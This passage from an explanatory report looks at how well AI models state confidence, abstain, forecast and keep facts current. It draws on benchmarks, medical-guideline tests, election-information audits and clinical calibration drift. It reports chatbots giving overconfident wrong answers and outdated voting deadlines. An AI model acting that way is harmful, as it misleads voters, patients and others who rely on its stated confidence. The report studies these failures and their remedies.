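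| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score from always stating that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
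| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

By this standard, the confidence figures of two of the five weak models were better than the baseline, and those of two others were close to it. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was much worse, mostly because it was often wrong when it gave a confidence of 80% or more. The two leading models had equal scores for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro owed much of its score to being right more often, while Claude Opus 4.6 gained more from telling its right answers from its wrong ones, which is also where the volunteer gained the most.

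More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at its low reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard one, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at the high one. Newer models were not always better, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than both older Gemini 2.5 models.

The work people now give to AI agents differs greatly from multiple-choice questions, because agents search through files and assemble an answer from several of them. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, audited this kind of work in September. He wrote a folder of fictional financial documents and 41 questions about them, such as whether a fund's rules allowed it to add to a holding. Leading models from six companies answered each question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the whole folder. They had to give a confidence from 0 to 100 with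 each answer.

With only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its confidence averaged about 98%, but about 83% of the answers were right. With the whole folder, its confidence for answers in the same range again averaged 98%, and 81% of them were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was better calibrated in this range. With only the relevant documents, its confidence averaged 94.5%, and 94.8% of its answers were right. With the whole folder, its confidence averaged 93.5%, and 89% were right.

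The gap for GPT-5.6-sol may be smaller than it appears, because Sánchez later found that his grading program had marked some right answers wrong, such as "$8.4M" when the reference answer was "$8.4 million". Accepting such equivalents changed 46 of nearly 1,470 answers from wrong to right, which would narrow the gap by about three points if the corrections were evenly spread. Under the original grading, the six models had stated at least 80% confidence for 72% of their wrong answers in the full folder. Under a provisional regrading, the share was about half. Sánchez concludes that someone who has to sign off on an answer should ask for a trace from each claim to the document behind it, because a confidence figure is no substitute.

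### Knowing when not to answer

A person can do without a percentage if the system reliably declines the questions it would get wrong. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a test of this from 6,000 difficult factual questions in fields that include health, law and business. The models get no documents or search tools, and the instructions tell them that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. The score is

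$$100 \times \frac{\text{correct} - \text{incorrect}}{\text{all questions}},$$

so a wrong answer cancels a right one and an abstention counts as zero. In November 2025 only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, managed 4.8. GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but on the questions it did not get right, it gave a wrong answer 81% of the time instead of a partial answer or none.

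Scores have risen a great deal since. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a version from October 2026 that leaves out questions that had become too easy, puts Claude Fable 5.2 first with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference between the two, about 12%, is the share of questions it answered wrongly. It gave a partial answer or none to about 9%. So when it lacked the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. Gemini 4 Carbon did so only 4% of the time, the lowest rate of any model. But a low rate alone does not make a model useful, because a model that declines almost every question can also have one.

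Deducting one point for a wrong answer corresponds to a 50% threshold in the formula from Kalai and colleagues. This rewards a model for answering whenever its answer is more likely right than wrong, which would be reckless for many medical questions. With the nine-point deduction for a 90% threshold, the same answers from Fable 5.2 would score about −29. This isn't a forecast, because the model might have declined more questions if it had been told about that penalty. But its first place doesn't show that it abstains often enough for high-stakes use. The test also doesn't measure calibration, because models don't have to state a probability.

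### Questions whose answers do not exist yet

Forecasting questions test language models on answers they cannot have seen in training. In March, for example, nobody knows how many cars Tesla will deliver by the end of the quarter. In *FutureEval*, a programme run by the forecasting website Metaculus, developers enter bots that give probabilities for such questions. The spring 2026 round had 173 bots and 297 questions. According to Metaculus, ten professional forecasters answered 99 of those questions as a benchmark for the ten best bots.

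ForecastBench, a similar test, compares AI models with superforecasters, people who have exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the models had probably matched the superforecasters.

The models could earn an equal score without being calibrated, because good discrimination can make up for poor calibration in the overall score, as with the overconfident forecaster C in the kidney example. Checking calibration therefore takes a separate test, such as a reliability diagram. Tournament bots are also built specially for forecasting, and someone who casually asks a chatbot for a probability may get a much worse estimate.

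A model can also give a good forecast without using its own judgement. Some questions in ForecastBench come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the forecaster receives the current market price. Dominus (2026) objected in *The Copier Line* that simply repeating that price would have been hard to beat. Of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August, 442 had done worse than the price, and none had done reliably better once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. A model that repeats an accurate price gives the user a good probability, but this doesn't show that it can judge its own chance of being right when it has no price to copy.

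### Calibrated statements and calibrated actions

When nobody can predict the answer to a question, the best response is to say so. Aggarwal tested whether language models do this in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (August 2026). He asked 12 leading models whether a share price would be higher ten trading days later, which is close to a coin flip. Prices rose in half of the 40 cases and fell in the other half, and all the dates came after the models' training data ended. Each model played an analyst's assistant and had to choose between giving the client a forecast of a rise or fall with a probability, searching the web, and declining because the outcome was unpredictable. The models were told that the search tool could not return information about the future.

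Aggarwal counted a model as committing whenever it chose to give a forecast. The models committed 6.5% of the time when given only the question, and 14.8% of the time when also given the current price and an earlier one. Adding a full panel of market indicators, such as moving averages and measures of momentum, raised the rate to 54.0%. When the panel visibly belonged to a different company, the rate fell to 3.5%.

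The panel might have contained some weak but real information. To check, Aggarwal ran a separate experiment with the same models and 24 events. The models committed 24.5% of the time with a thin panel of a few figures and 37.6% of the time with a full panel of real data. He then replaced every figure with a value from a different date, adjusted to keep the panel consistent so that nothing looked wrong. The models committed 36.8% of the time, statistically equivalent to the result with real data, so a panel that only looked authoritative was enough to make them commit more often.

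Those averages describe few individual models. In the second experiment, three Claude models accounted for nearly all the effect, committing 1.4% of the time with the thin panel and 40.3% with either real or invented data. Four models never committed, although one of these mostly produced output that Aggarwal's program could not read. Three committed almost every time, whatever they were given, and the other two responded weakly. Larger models were not consistently better or worse, so a buyer would have to test the particular model.

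The probabilities the models stated hardly changed. In the experiment with 40 cases, they were on average 4.7 percentage points from 50% with the bare question and 7.7 points from 50% with the full panel, while commitment rose by almost 48 points.

A system can therefore state a well-calibrated probability and still make a bad decision. Calibration usually refers to a system's statements, but here its actions are also calibrated if it acts only when the probability is high enough to make acting the better choice. Suppose a trade wins or loses $10 and costs $1 in fees. It is worth making only if the chance of winning is above 55%. If a system honestly states 52% and buys anyway, checking its stated probabilities would not reveal the mistake.

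Aggarwal's definition of commitment is arguably too broad. It includes a forecast of 51%, which is more or less what the client should be told. If only forecasts at least 15 points away from 50% count, the models committed in 7.5% of cases with the full panel, not 54.0%. This difference matters a good deal to a person who reads the number before deciding, but it is less reassuring when software passes the recommendation directly to another program that buys or sells.

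The forecasts also did worse on these cases than always saying 50% would have, with a Brier score of 0.281 compared with 0.250 (lower is better). When the models gave a 55–65% chance of a rise, the price rose only 35% of the time. But the models agreed with each other 90% of the time, and the 257 forecasts covered only 40 cases, so a single period when prices reversed direction could account for much of the poor result.

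The models did not fail for lack of understanding. In three further domains, Aggarwal asked them questions that the panels could answer, such as whether an indicator was above a certain level, and 99.9% of their answers were right. When he told them to decide whether a question was knowable before acting, they called it unknowable 90% of the time and then committed in only 0.4% of those cases. This instruction cut commitment with the full panel from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an instruction of the same length to be thorough and diligent cut it only to 47.6%.

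### Repairing the figure

The cheapest repair leaves the model alone and corrects its confidence afterwards. It needs a set of cases with known answers that resemble the ones the system will meet. Temperature scaling fits a single number, $T$, to those cases. If $z_i$ is the raw score a model gives to option $i$, its probability becomes

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

and one chooses the $T$ that makes the correct answers most probable overall. A $T$ above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, and the order of the options stays the same, so accuracy does not change. For a single stated percentage, the equivalent is to divide the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by $T$. The log-odds of 98% are 3.89 and those of 82% are 1.52, so a $T$ of about 2.6 would correct GPT-5.6-sol's typical figure in the audit.

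After that correction, GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence would be about 82% for nearly every answer. Like forecaster A's 30% for every patient, that figure would be right on average, but it wouldn't help a user decide which answers to doubt, because rescaling can't add discrimination that the original figures lack.

Isotonic regression is more flexible. It sorts the cases by stated confidence and finds the best-fitting corrected figures that never fall as stated confidence rises. Where the observed frequencies go down instead of up, it merges the neighbouring groups. Fable 5's answers in the audit, with only the relevant documents, show how this works:

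| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–59% | 1 | 1 | 100% | 69% |
| 60–79% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 69% |
| 80–89% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 69% |
| 90–100% | 97 | 92 | 95% | 95% |

The share of right answers falls across the first three groups, so the method merges them into one group with 18 right answers out of 26. The corrected figures are 69% and 95%. With so few answers below 90%, the 69% is only a rough estimate, and isotonic regression generally needs more data than temperature scaling. The correction can also go wrong when the task changes. When Fable 5 had to search the whole folder, 89% of its answers in the top group were right, so the corrected 95% would have been too high.

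Sampling needs no access to the model's internal probabilities. The user asks the same question perhaps 20 times, groups the answers that mean the same thing and calculates the share in the largest group. This costs 20 times as much as one answer, and someone has to decide when two differently worded recommendations agree. Agreement in 18 of 20 answers can be treated as a 90% chance of being right only after checking the method against known answers. Sampling catches errors that vary between attempts, like the three birthdays, but misses errors the model repeats every time. Asking different companies' models is of limited help. In the audit by Sánchez, the six models tended to fail on the same questions. The average correlation between two models' failures was 0.43, or 0.21 after the provisional regrading.

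A developer can also build the scoring rule into training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, did this for models that answer questions from supplied documents. During training the model writes several answers to each question. An answer that is given with confidence $c$ earns

$$2y - 1 - 0.5\,(c-y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $c$ is the average probability of its tokens. The last term is a Brier penalty. A wrong answer with 90% confidence earns about −1.41, and one with 20% confidence earns −1.02.

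The reward for "I don't know" depends on how many of the model's other attempts at the question were right. Suppose one was right and five were wrong. The method initially treats every level of accuracy on that question as equally likely, so after these six attempts it computes a 94% probability that the model's accuracy is below one half, and the reward for abstaining is about +0.44. If five were right and one was wrong, the reward is about −0.44. The model therefore learns to abstain only on questions it usually gets wrong.

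This method reduced the ECE by an average of 30.8% across two models and three sets of questions. It requires questions with known answers and control over the model's training. The threshold of one half is again low for high-stakes use, though a developer could raise it. The training also improves the token probabilities, but a percentage the model states in words might not improve with them.

Training on fixed confidence figures is riskier. Aggarwal trained a small model to decline unknowable questions, using 540 invented cases on subjects such as dice and coins. Every yes-or-no answer in the training examples carried a probability of either 90% or 10%. When a later prompt didn't let the model reason before answering, its confidence on answerable questions averaged 84%, but it was right 57% of the time.

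Another way to improve calibration is to change which documents the model reads. Ordinary retrieval picks the documents most relevant to a question, and one of them may lead to a confident mistake. *Reliable Decision‑Making via Calibration‑Oriented Retrieval‑Augmented Generation* proposes choosing documents so that the decisions people make with the answer are well calibrated, and reports better calibration and accuracy than other methods on several datasets. To learn this, a system needs examples that link documents to decisions and show which decisions turned out right. It may choose less suitable documents when the user's decision differs from those in the examples. The method also can't help when no document could settle the question, and Aggarwal's panels show that extra material may then do harm.

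None of these methods directly controls whether a system acts. Aggarwal tried to train a small model to make that decision. This worked on the original 40 share-price cases, where the model never committed, even with the full panel. He then repeated the training with 24 of the 540 examples removed and tested the result with the prompt that allowed no reasoning. In one of four runs, the model committed on all 48 unknowable questions about cryptocurrency and weather and gave a probability for each.

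## Outdated facts in what a model has learned and what it looks up

The methods for correcting a model's confidence rely on questions with known answers, and some of those answers change. Suppose a hospital tested the physician's AI assistant last year and found it well calibrated. If a medical society has since replaced its guideline on blood-pressure drugs, some answers that were right are now wrong, and the assistant may still give them with the same confidence.

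Information currency is the degree to which the facts, sources and data behind an answer are still valid when someone makes the decision. For a single fact, it depends on when the fact last changed, when the model or source last recorded it, and when the person decides. The information is outdated if the fact changed after it was recorded and before the decision. Age alone doesn't determine whether a source is outdated, because a ten-year-old page about a rule is still current if the rule hasn't changed.

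The date when information was recorded is often hard to find. Medical guidelines draw on systematic reviews, which combine the studies on a question. A review can include only what its authors found when they last searched the literature. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* examined 300 reviews, 90% of which gave the date of that search. The median delay from search to publication was eight months, and about one in ten took more than 18 months. Only 47% of the abstracts gave the search date, so someone who reads just the abstract will often have to rely on the publication date and will think the review is more current than it is.

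Facts learned by a language model are even harder to date. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. But a page collected just before the cutoff may still describe a rule that changed years earlier, so each fact in effect has its own recording date.

### Answers that used to be right

In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) distinguished outdated answers, which were once correct, from invented ones, which never were, by comparing models' answers with dated lists of who had held a position. In their example, A coached a team until 2020, B coached it from 2020 to 2023, and C has coached it since. If someone asks in 2026 who the coach is, C is correct, A and B are outdated, and any other name is invented.

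| Model's cutoff | Answer | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | C | Stable-correct |
| 2024 | A or B | Anachronism |
| 2022 | B | Obsolete-current |
| 2022 | A | Stale recall |
| 2022 | D, who never coached the team | Confabulation |

The training cutoff fully explains only the obsolete-current answer, because B was still the coach when the training data ended. A had already left by then, so a model that names A is out of date even by the standard of its own training data, and more recent data might not fix that.

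Llama-2, the oldest of the six models tested, gave 355 answers that had once been right about facts that changed after its cutoff, and 864 that matched nobody on the list. Some of the 864 may be due to errors in the list or in matching names. Outdated answers were still probably the smaller problem for this model, but they are harder to catch because, for example, many old articles confirm the name of a former coach.

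A model's confidence gives little indication that a fact has changed since its cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues tested whether 11 existing measures of uncertainty or correctness could identify changed facts, using questions about years after each model's cutoff. The measures' average AUROCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. The models' confidence was also higher for 31% of their stale-recall answers than for a typical correct answer. All six models were small by current standards, and the facts concerned heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners, so the results may not apply to leading assistants or to medicine.

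### Superseded medical guidelines

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, ran a test of medical knowledge called TempoMed-Bench. They gathered 23,195 candidate papers from a free archive of biomedical research and used a language model to link each guideline to earlier versions from the same organisation on the same topic. This produced 3,411 chains of versions. Where they had the full text of both an old and a new version, they used one model to find recommendations that had changed for the same patients and the same decision, and another to check the results. They turned each of the remaining 721 changes into a multiple-choice question.

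One question describes a Korean woman with a body mass index of 24.2, a waist of 87 cm, diabetes and a fatty liver. Under the Korean obesity society's 2022 guideline she was not obese, because the threshold was an index of 25. Under the 2024 version, doctors should also confirm excess fat another way, such as by measuring the waist, and she has clinical obesity. The question names the society and the year 2024. The options are the current recommendation, the one it replaced, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know".

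| Model | Current | Superseded | Other wrong option | "I don't know" | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% | 0.2% |

When GPT-5 picked a wrong option, it picked the superseded recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 64% for the much smaller Llama model and 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. So the stronger model seldom chose advice that no guideline had given, and most of its errors were outdated advice. GPT-5 is now several generations old, and current models may well have learned more of the recent guidelines. Language models also wrote the questions, so the answer key may contain mistakes.

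Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the knowledge cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest this is because new guidelines appear less often in training data, while other papers have cited the older ones for years. A cutoff date is therefore a poor guide to what a model has learned, since the model may have learned very little about a guideline published a few months before it.

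The models did far worse when the question named the year of the older guideline, which made the superseded recommendation the right answer. Their accuracy was then 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current recommendations. The models would show this pattern if they always chose the newest advice, regardless of the year in the question. That would suit a physician treating a patient today, but not someone judging whether a treatment in 2019 followed the guidance of the time.

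For every year from 2000 to 2026, Guan and colleagues also asked models whether they agreed with the old statement and with the new one, according to the latest guideline at that date. A model that had learned the history correctly would switch from the old statement to the new one in the right year. GPT-5 did this in under 4% of cases, and in 78% its answers formed no coherent pattern. The scoring is strict, since one stray answer among 54 can break a pattern, but the result suggests that GPT-5 had learned little about when the advice changed.

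### Confidence that expires

How much confidence an answer should lose as its source ages depends partly on how quickly such sources go out of date. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania and colleagues (2007) followed 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures published between 1995 and 2005. They looked for signals that a review needed updating, such as a change in statistical significance or a change of at least 50% in the size of an effect, for a main outcome or for deaths. New information about harm also counted, as did a new finding about effectiveness that would affect clinical decisions. The median time from publication to the first signal was 5.5 years (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.6 years).

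If signals arrive at a constant rate, the share of reviews still free of them after $t$ years is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/5.5}.$$

After two years this gives 78%, close to the study's count of 77%, since 23% of the reviews had a signal by then. Suppose an answer based on a new review has a 95% chance of being right, and any signal makes it wrong. Two years later, the chance that the answer is still right is 0.95 × 0.78, or about 74%.

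That is too pessimistic, because new evidence doesn't always reverse the advice. A newly discovered side effect may add a warning to a prescription that is still the right one. If a signal reverses the answer with probability $r$, an answer that starts with probability $p_0$ of being right has, after $t$ years, a probability of

$$p_0\,\big[1 - r\,(1 - S(t))\big].$$

This leaves out the small chance that new evidence turns a wrong answer into a right one. The 74% result uses $r = 1$. The result rises to 84% with $r = 1/2$ and 90% with $r = 1/4$.

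Studies of Cochrane, an organisation that publishes and updates systematic reviews, suggest that reversals are rare. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* found a changed conclusion in 8 of 204 updated reviews, and *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* cites earlier figures of 3% to 9%. Setting $r$ to 4% would leave the answer at 94%. But those percentages are based on all updates, and 111 of the 204 had added no new trials to the main analysis. Shojania and colleagues counted only changes important enough to justify an update, so the right value of $r$ is probably higher than 4%, though these studies don't provide it.

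If the two years start at the last search instead of at publication, only 11% of the reviews had a signal in that time. At that rate, the answer would still have about an 85% chance of being right even if every signal reversed the advice. But reviews of cardiovascular topics went out of date at 2.7 times the rate of the others, so the average understates the risk of outdated advice about blood-pressure drugs.

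This calculation also shows that premise 3 is too strict. It made current information a condition of calibration, but a system with two-year-old information could be well calibrated if it lowered its stated confidence from 95% to 84% and 84% of its answers were correct. Calibration requires that *the information is current, or that the stated confidence allows for the chance that it is not*. The models Elbadry and colleagues tested showed little sign of making that allowance. Even a system that did would be less useful than one with current information, because it would lower its confidence in every answer of the same age, when checking the medical society's website might show which advice had changed.

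### What goes wrong when the model searches

Most assistants can now use retrieval, which means looking up documents at the time of the question and giving them to the model. The evidence so far is that retrieval helps less than one would expect, given that it lets the model read documents newer than its knowledge cutoff.

Guan and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 two sets of biomedical search tools, ToolUniverse and Biomni. They report that accuracy changed by between −3.15 and +14.14 percentage points, but the largest gain was on questions about superseded guidelines. On questions about current recommendations, the change ranged from −3.15 to +5.6 points.

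| Model | Search tools | Current recommendations | Superseded recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | None | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

The starting figures are higher than the 71% in the main test, apparently because they leave out invalid answers and "I don't know" responses. Search improved every score on the old guidelines, where the models were least accurate, but it made two of the four combinations worse on current advice.

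A study commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested newer systems on voting information for the 2026 US midterms. McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR on the study, which covered seven chatbots and AI search tools. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), by the nonprofit's founder, gives the main results. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The share of such faulty answers was about 33% for Claude, 25% for Copilot and 10% for ChatGPT. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

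These systems cited plenty of sources, about ten per answer across the whole study. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the website. The 13.9% figure also combines outdated answers with other errors, so we can't tell from it how many errors came from old information.

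*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) counted outdated answers separately from other inaccurate ones. In June, the researchers asked six models with web search switched on about voting in ten states. In English, 6% of the answers were outdated, another 6% were inaccurate in some other way, and 16% were incomplete or unclear. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave outdated answers 20% of the time. The researchers had chosen states partly because their rules had recently changed, so the national rate of outdated answers is probably lower. They asked each question only once per model and language, so small differences between models are unreliable.

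Sometimes the model doesn't search at all. De la Fuente and colleagues think this was probably the case for answers without citations. Only a third of those answers were complete and accurate, compared with 71% of all English answers. Many systems search only when the model seems unsure, which works poorly if the model is confident about facts that have changed. Elbadry and colleagues simulated selective searching, with enough searches for 20% of the questions. The best trigger based on existing signals, such as the model's confidence, caught 34% of the errors caused by changed facts.

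They also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the models' internal activity to predict whether a fact had changed since the cutoff. With the same number of searches, it caught 66%. A model cannot have learned about an event that came after its training, so the probe must be detecting something else, perhaps signs that a position was likely to change hands, but the researchers have not established what. Using the probe requires access to the model's internals, which customers of the large AI companies generally don't have.

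When the model does search, an old page may come up before the new one. If Arizona officials cannot verify a voter's ballot signature, the voter has a few days after the election to fix the problem. The law used to allow five business days in elections that included a federal office, but a temporary law changed this to five calendar days for elections from 2024 to 2026. This moved the November 2026 deadline from Tuesday the 10th to Sunday the 8th. Five of the six models gave the old rule.

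No model got more than 70% of the Arizona questions right, and the models' scores were close together. De la Fuente and colleagues take this as a sign that up-to-date information was hard to find. In Ohio, accuracy ranged from 30% to 83%, which suggests differences between the models. The researchers advise election officials to look for old pages and PDFs still on their websites, since chatbots now read them too.

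A model may find the right document and still answer wrongly if the search also returns others that disagree with it. Guan and colleagues describe a model that wrongly answered a question about follow-up for patients with a rare tumour of the digestive tract, even though it had found the 2022 Spanish guideline on which the question was based. They attribute the error to conflicting information in the other documents it retrieved, and the web search did list several other guidelines, some dating back to 2016. But the model may instead never have read the guideline's advice on follow-up, because one of the records it opened for that guideline contained only the abstract, which doesn't mention follow-up.

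Outdated information is hardest to catch when a source's text is unchanged but no longer has the same authority. All six models told Pennsylvania voters, in English, Spanish or both, that officials could reject a mail-in ballot just because the date on its outer envelope was missing or wrong. A court had ruled in 2025 that this could not by itself disqualify an otherwise valid ballot. Such a ruling can leave a statute's wording unchanged, so a model can quote the law accurately and still get the rule wrong. Similarly, an overruled judgment stays in the law reports, and copies of a retracted medical paper may circulate without the retraction notice. To catch these cases, a system has to look up a source's current status as well as its contents.

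### Dates, validity periods and expiry rules

The simplest remedy is to show, next to each claim, the date on which somebody last checked the facts. For a systematic review, that is the date of the last search. The date a web page was last updated is less useful, because the update may only have fixed a typing error. For the prescription, the physician would want to see which version of the guideline the advice came from, when its authors last searched for evidence, and whether the assistant had looked for a later version.

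A validity period goes further by storing when a rule starts and stops applying. Arizona's rule of five calendar days would carry the label "elections from 2024 to 2026". A system answering a question about November 2026 would select the rule in force on that date, no matter how many older pages mentioned business days. It could also answer questions about the past, which the models in TempoMed-Bench answered badly. Validity periods work well for tax years, election cycles and temporary laws, where the end date is known in advance. Nobody could have entered an end date for Pennsylvania's envelope rule before the court ruled, so somebody still has to watch for changes and add an end date to the old entry.

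If nobody knows when a fact will change, an expiry rule sets a date by which someone must check it again. Shojania and colleagues found that 4% of reviews had a signal for updating within a year of the last search, and 11% had one within two years. A clinic willing to accept about a 5% chance of missing a change would therefore recheck a review one year after its last search. It should count from the search rather than from publication, because 7% of the reviews already had a signal when they were published.

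Such rules are hard to follow. Cochrane recommended updating reviews every two years, but according to *The global stock of research evidence relevant to health systems policymaking*, only 30% of the 501 Cochrane reviews in one collection met that standard in 2013. A fixed interval may also waste effort. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* questions the two-year rule because so few updates change the conclusions. *A surveillance system to assess the need for updating systematic reviews* describes an approach that takes less work, in which researchers regularly check for new evidence and give each review a priority for updating.

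The interval can also depend on how often the particular fact has changed before. Elbadry and colleagues estimate the chance of a change as

$$1 - e^{-\rho t},$$

where $\rho$ is the average number of changes per year before the cutoff and $t$ is the number of years since. A post that has changed hands every two years has a 39% chance of a new holder after one year. For a post that changes every 20 years, the chance is about 5%. This rule needs no access to the model, and it reached an AUROC of 0.71 on facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff, well above the confidence measures. The probe reached 0.91 on the same questions. For facts with no earlier changes, the formula always gives zero and is useless, so a rule that has stood for decades still needs someone to check it.

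AI companies can also connect their assistants to a source that someone else keeps up to date. In October 2026, Anthropic planned to give Claude voting information from the organisation Democracy Works (Newsradio WOOD, *Anthropic To Add Voter Data To Claude AI Before Midterms*, 2026). OpenAI had a partnership with the same organisation. Schaul and Duncan (*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, 2026) nevertheless found significant errors when the Washington Post had six chatbots produce more than 3,000 guides for addresses across the country. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that was not on the ballot. Many of the errors came from websites cited by the chatbots that appeared to be partly written by AI. A reliable source protects the user only if the system consults it for the user's question and prefers it to other search results.

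## How calibration decays when the cases change

A system with accurate, current facts can still give the wrong probabilities, because calibration also depends on the cases it is used on. A kidney risk score that was well calibrated for a clinic's patients ten years ago may overestimate risk for today's patients, even if no guideline has changed. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases developers used to build or test a system and the cases it is used on now.

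### Three kinds of shift

Let $X$ be the inputs, such as age and laboratory results, and $Y$ the outcome. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines a shift as any change in how $X$ and $Y$ occur together, and distinguishes several kinds.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (prior probability or label shift) | How common the outcome is, $P(Y)$ | What patients with and without the outcome look like, $P(X \mid Y)$ | An epidemic ends, so fewer people with a cough have the disease |
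| Case mix (covariate shift) | Which patients come, $P(X)$ | The risk of a patient with given inputs, $P(Y \mid X)$ | A clinic starts to take older patients |
| Relationship (concept shift) | The risk of a patient with given inputs, $P(Y \mid X)$ | Nothing in particular | A laboratory adopts a test that gives higher readings for the same blood |

The effect of a new base rate is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a score gives a patient a 50% chance of having a condition, and that this figure was calibrated when 10% of patients had it. The odds of an event are its probability divided by one minus that probability, so the odds were 1/9 for a typical patient and 1 for this one. The patient's symptoms and test results had therefore multiplied the odds by nine. If the rate falls to 5% and nothing else changes, the starting odds are 1/19 and the same evidence still multiplies them by nine:

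$$\text{odds} = \frac{1}{19} \times 9 = \frac{9}{19}, \qquad \text{probability} = \frac{9}{9+19} \approx 32\%.$$

The same correction multiplies every patient's odds by 9/19, so a score of 20% should become 11%, and 90% should become 81%. The patients stay in the same order. The AUROC doesn't change either, because it compares the scores of patients who have the condition with the scores of those who don't, and neither set of scores has changed. A hospital that tested only discrimination would find nothing wrong. But if it treated everyone who scored above 40%, it would treat this patient, whose real risk is now 32%.

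*Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) notes that this correction needs no new model. It does depend on knowing why the rate changed. Suppose the rate fell to 5% because fewer frail patients were coming, while the risk for patients with the same inputs stayed the same. The 50% would still be correct, and lowering it to 32% would introduce an error. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that this mistake can make calibration drastically worse, and proposes a method for telling the two causes apart in medical images.

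In theory, a model that has learned every patient's risk correctly stays calibrated when the case mix changes, but few models have done so. In the earlier kidney example, forecaster B's 10% was right on average for 300 patients, though the real rate was 40% among the 50 who took a certain painkiller and 4% among the rest. If 150 of another 300 similar patients took the painkiller, 66 of the 300, or 22%, would have reduced function. The clinic's threshold for holding a prescription was 20%, so B's 10% would now lead to the wrong decision for the group as a whole.

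Calibration is hardest to repair when the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed, because nobody knows how it has changed until someone collects and examines new outcomes.

### What happened to systems in use

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis, Lasko and colleagues built seven models from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and followed them over the next nine years. All seven kept their ability to rank patients by risk but increasingly overpredicted that risk. The overprediction was closely linked to changes in how common kidney injury was.

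Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) found something similar in a much larger study of the same health system, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*. They examined a score that estimates a veteran's chance of going into hospital or dying within 90 days, using the original formula to recalculate it for more than five million veterans a year. Hospital admission or death followed 3.8% of the 2016 scores and 3.0% of the 2020 scores, but the average prediction was 3.7% in both years. The AUROC remained stable, while the predictions for the highest-risk groups became miscalibrated.

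Among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, the share who were hospitalized or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. Kolla and colleagues estimate that false positives rose by about 18,000. The base rate fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, and the odds correction for that fall turns 18.3% into roughly 14.9%, so the lower base rate could explain most of the decline. There was little drift before the pandemic, and some of the later change may have happened because people stayed away from hospitals, not because they were healthier.

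*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) follows four systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after they went into use. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds in that time. The study measures calibration by fitting a straight line that predicts the log-odds of the outcome from the log-odds of the forecast. A calibrated system has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, and a slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme. Each cell below gives the figures at validation, in the first six months of use, and after that.

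| System | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
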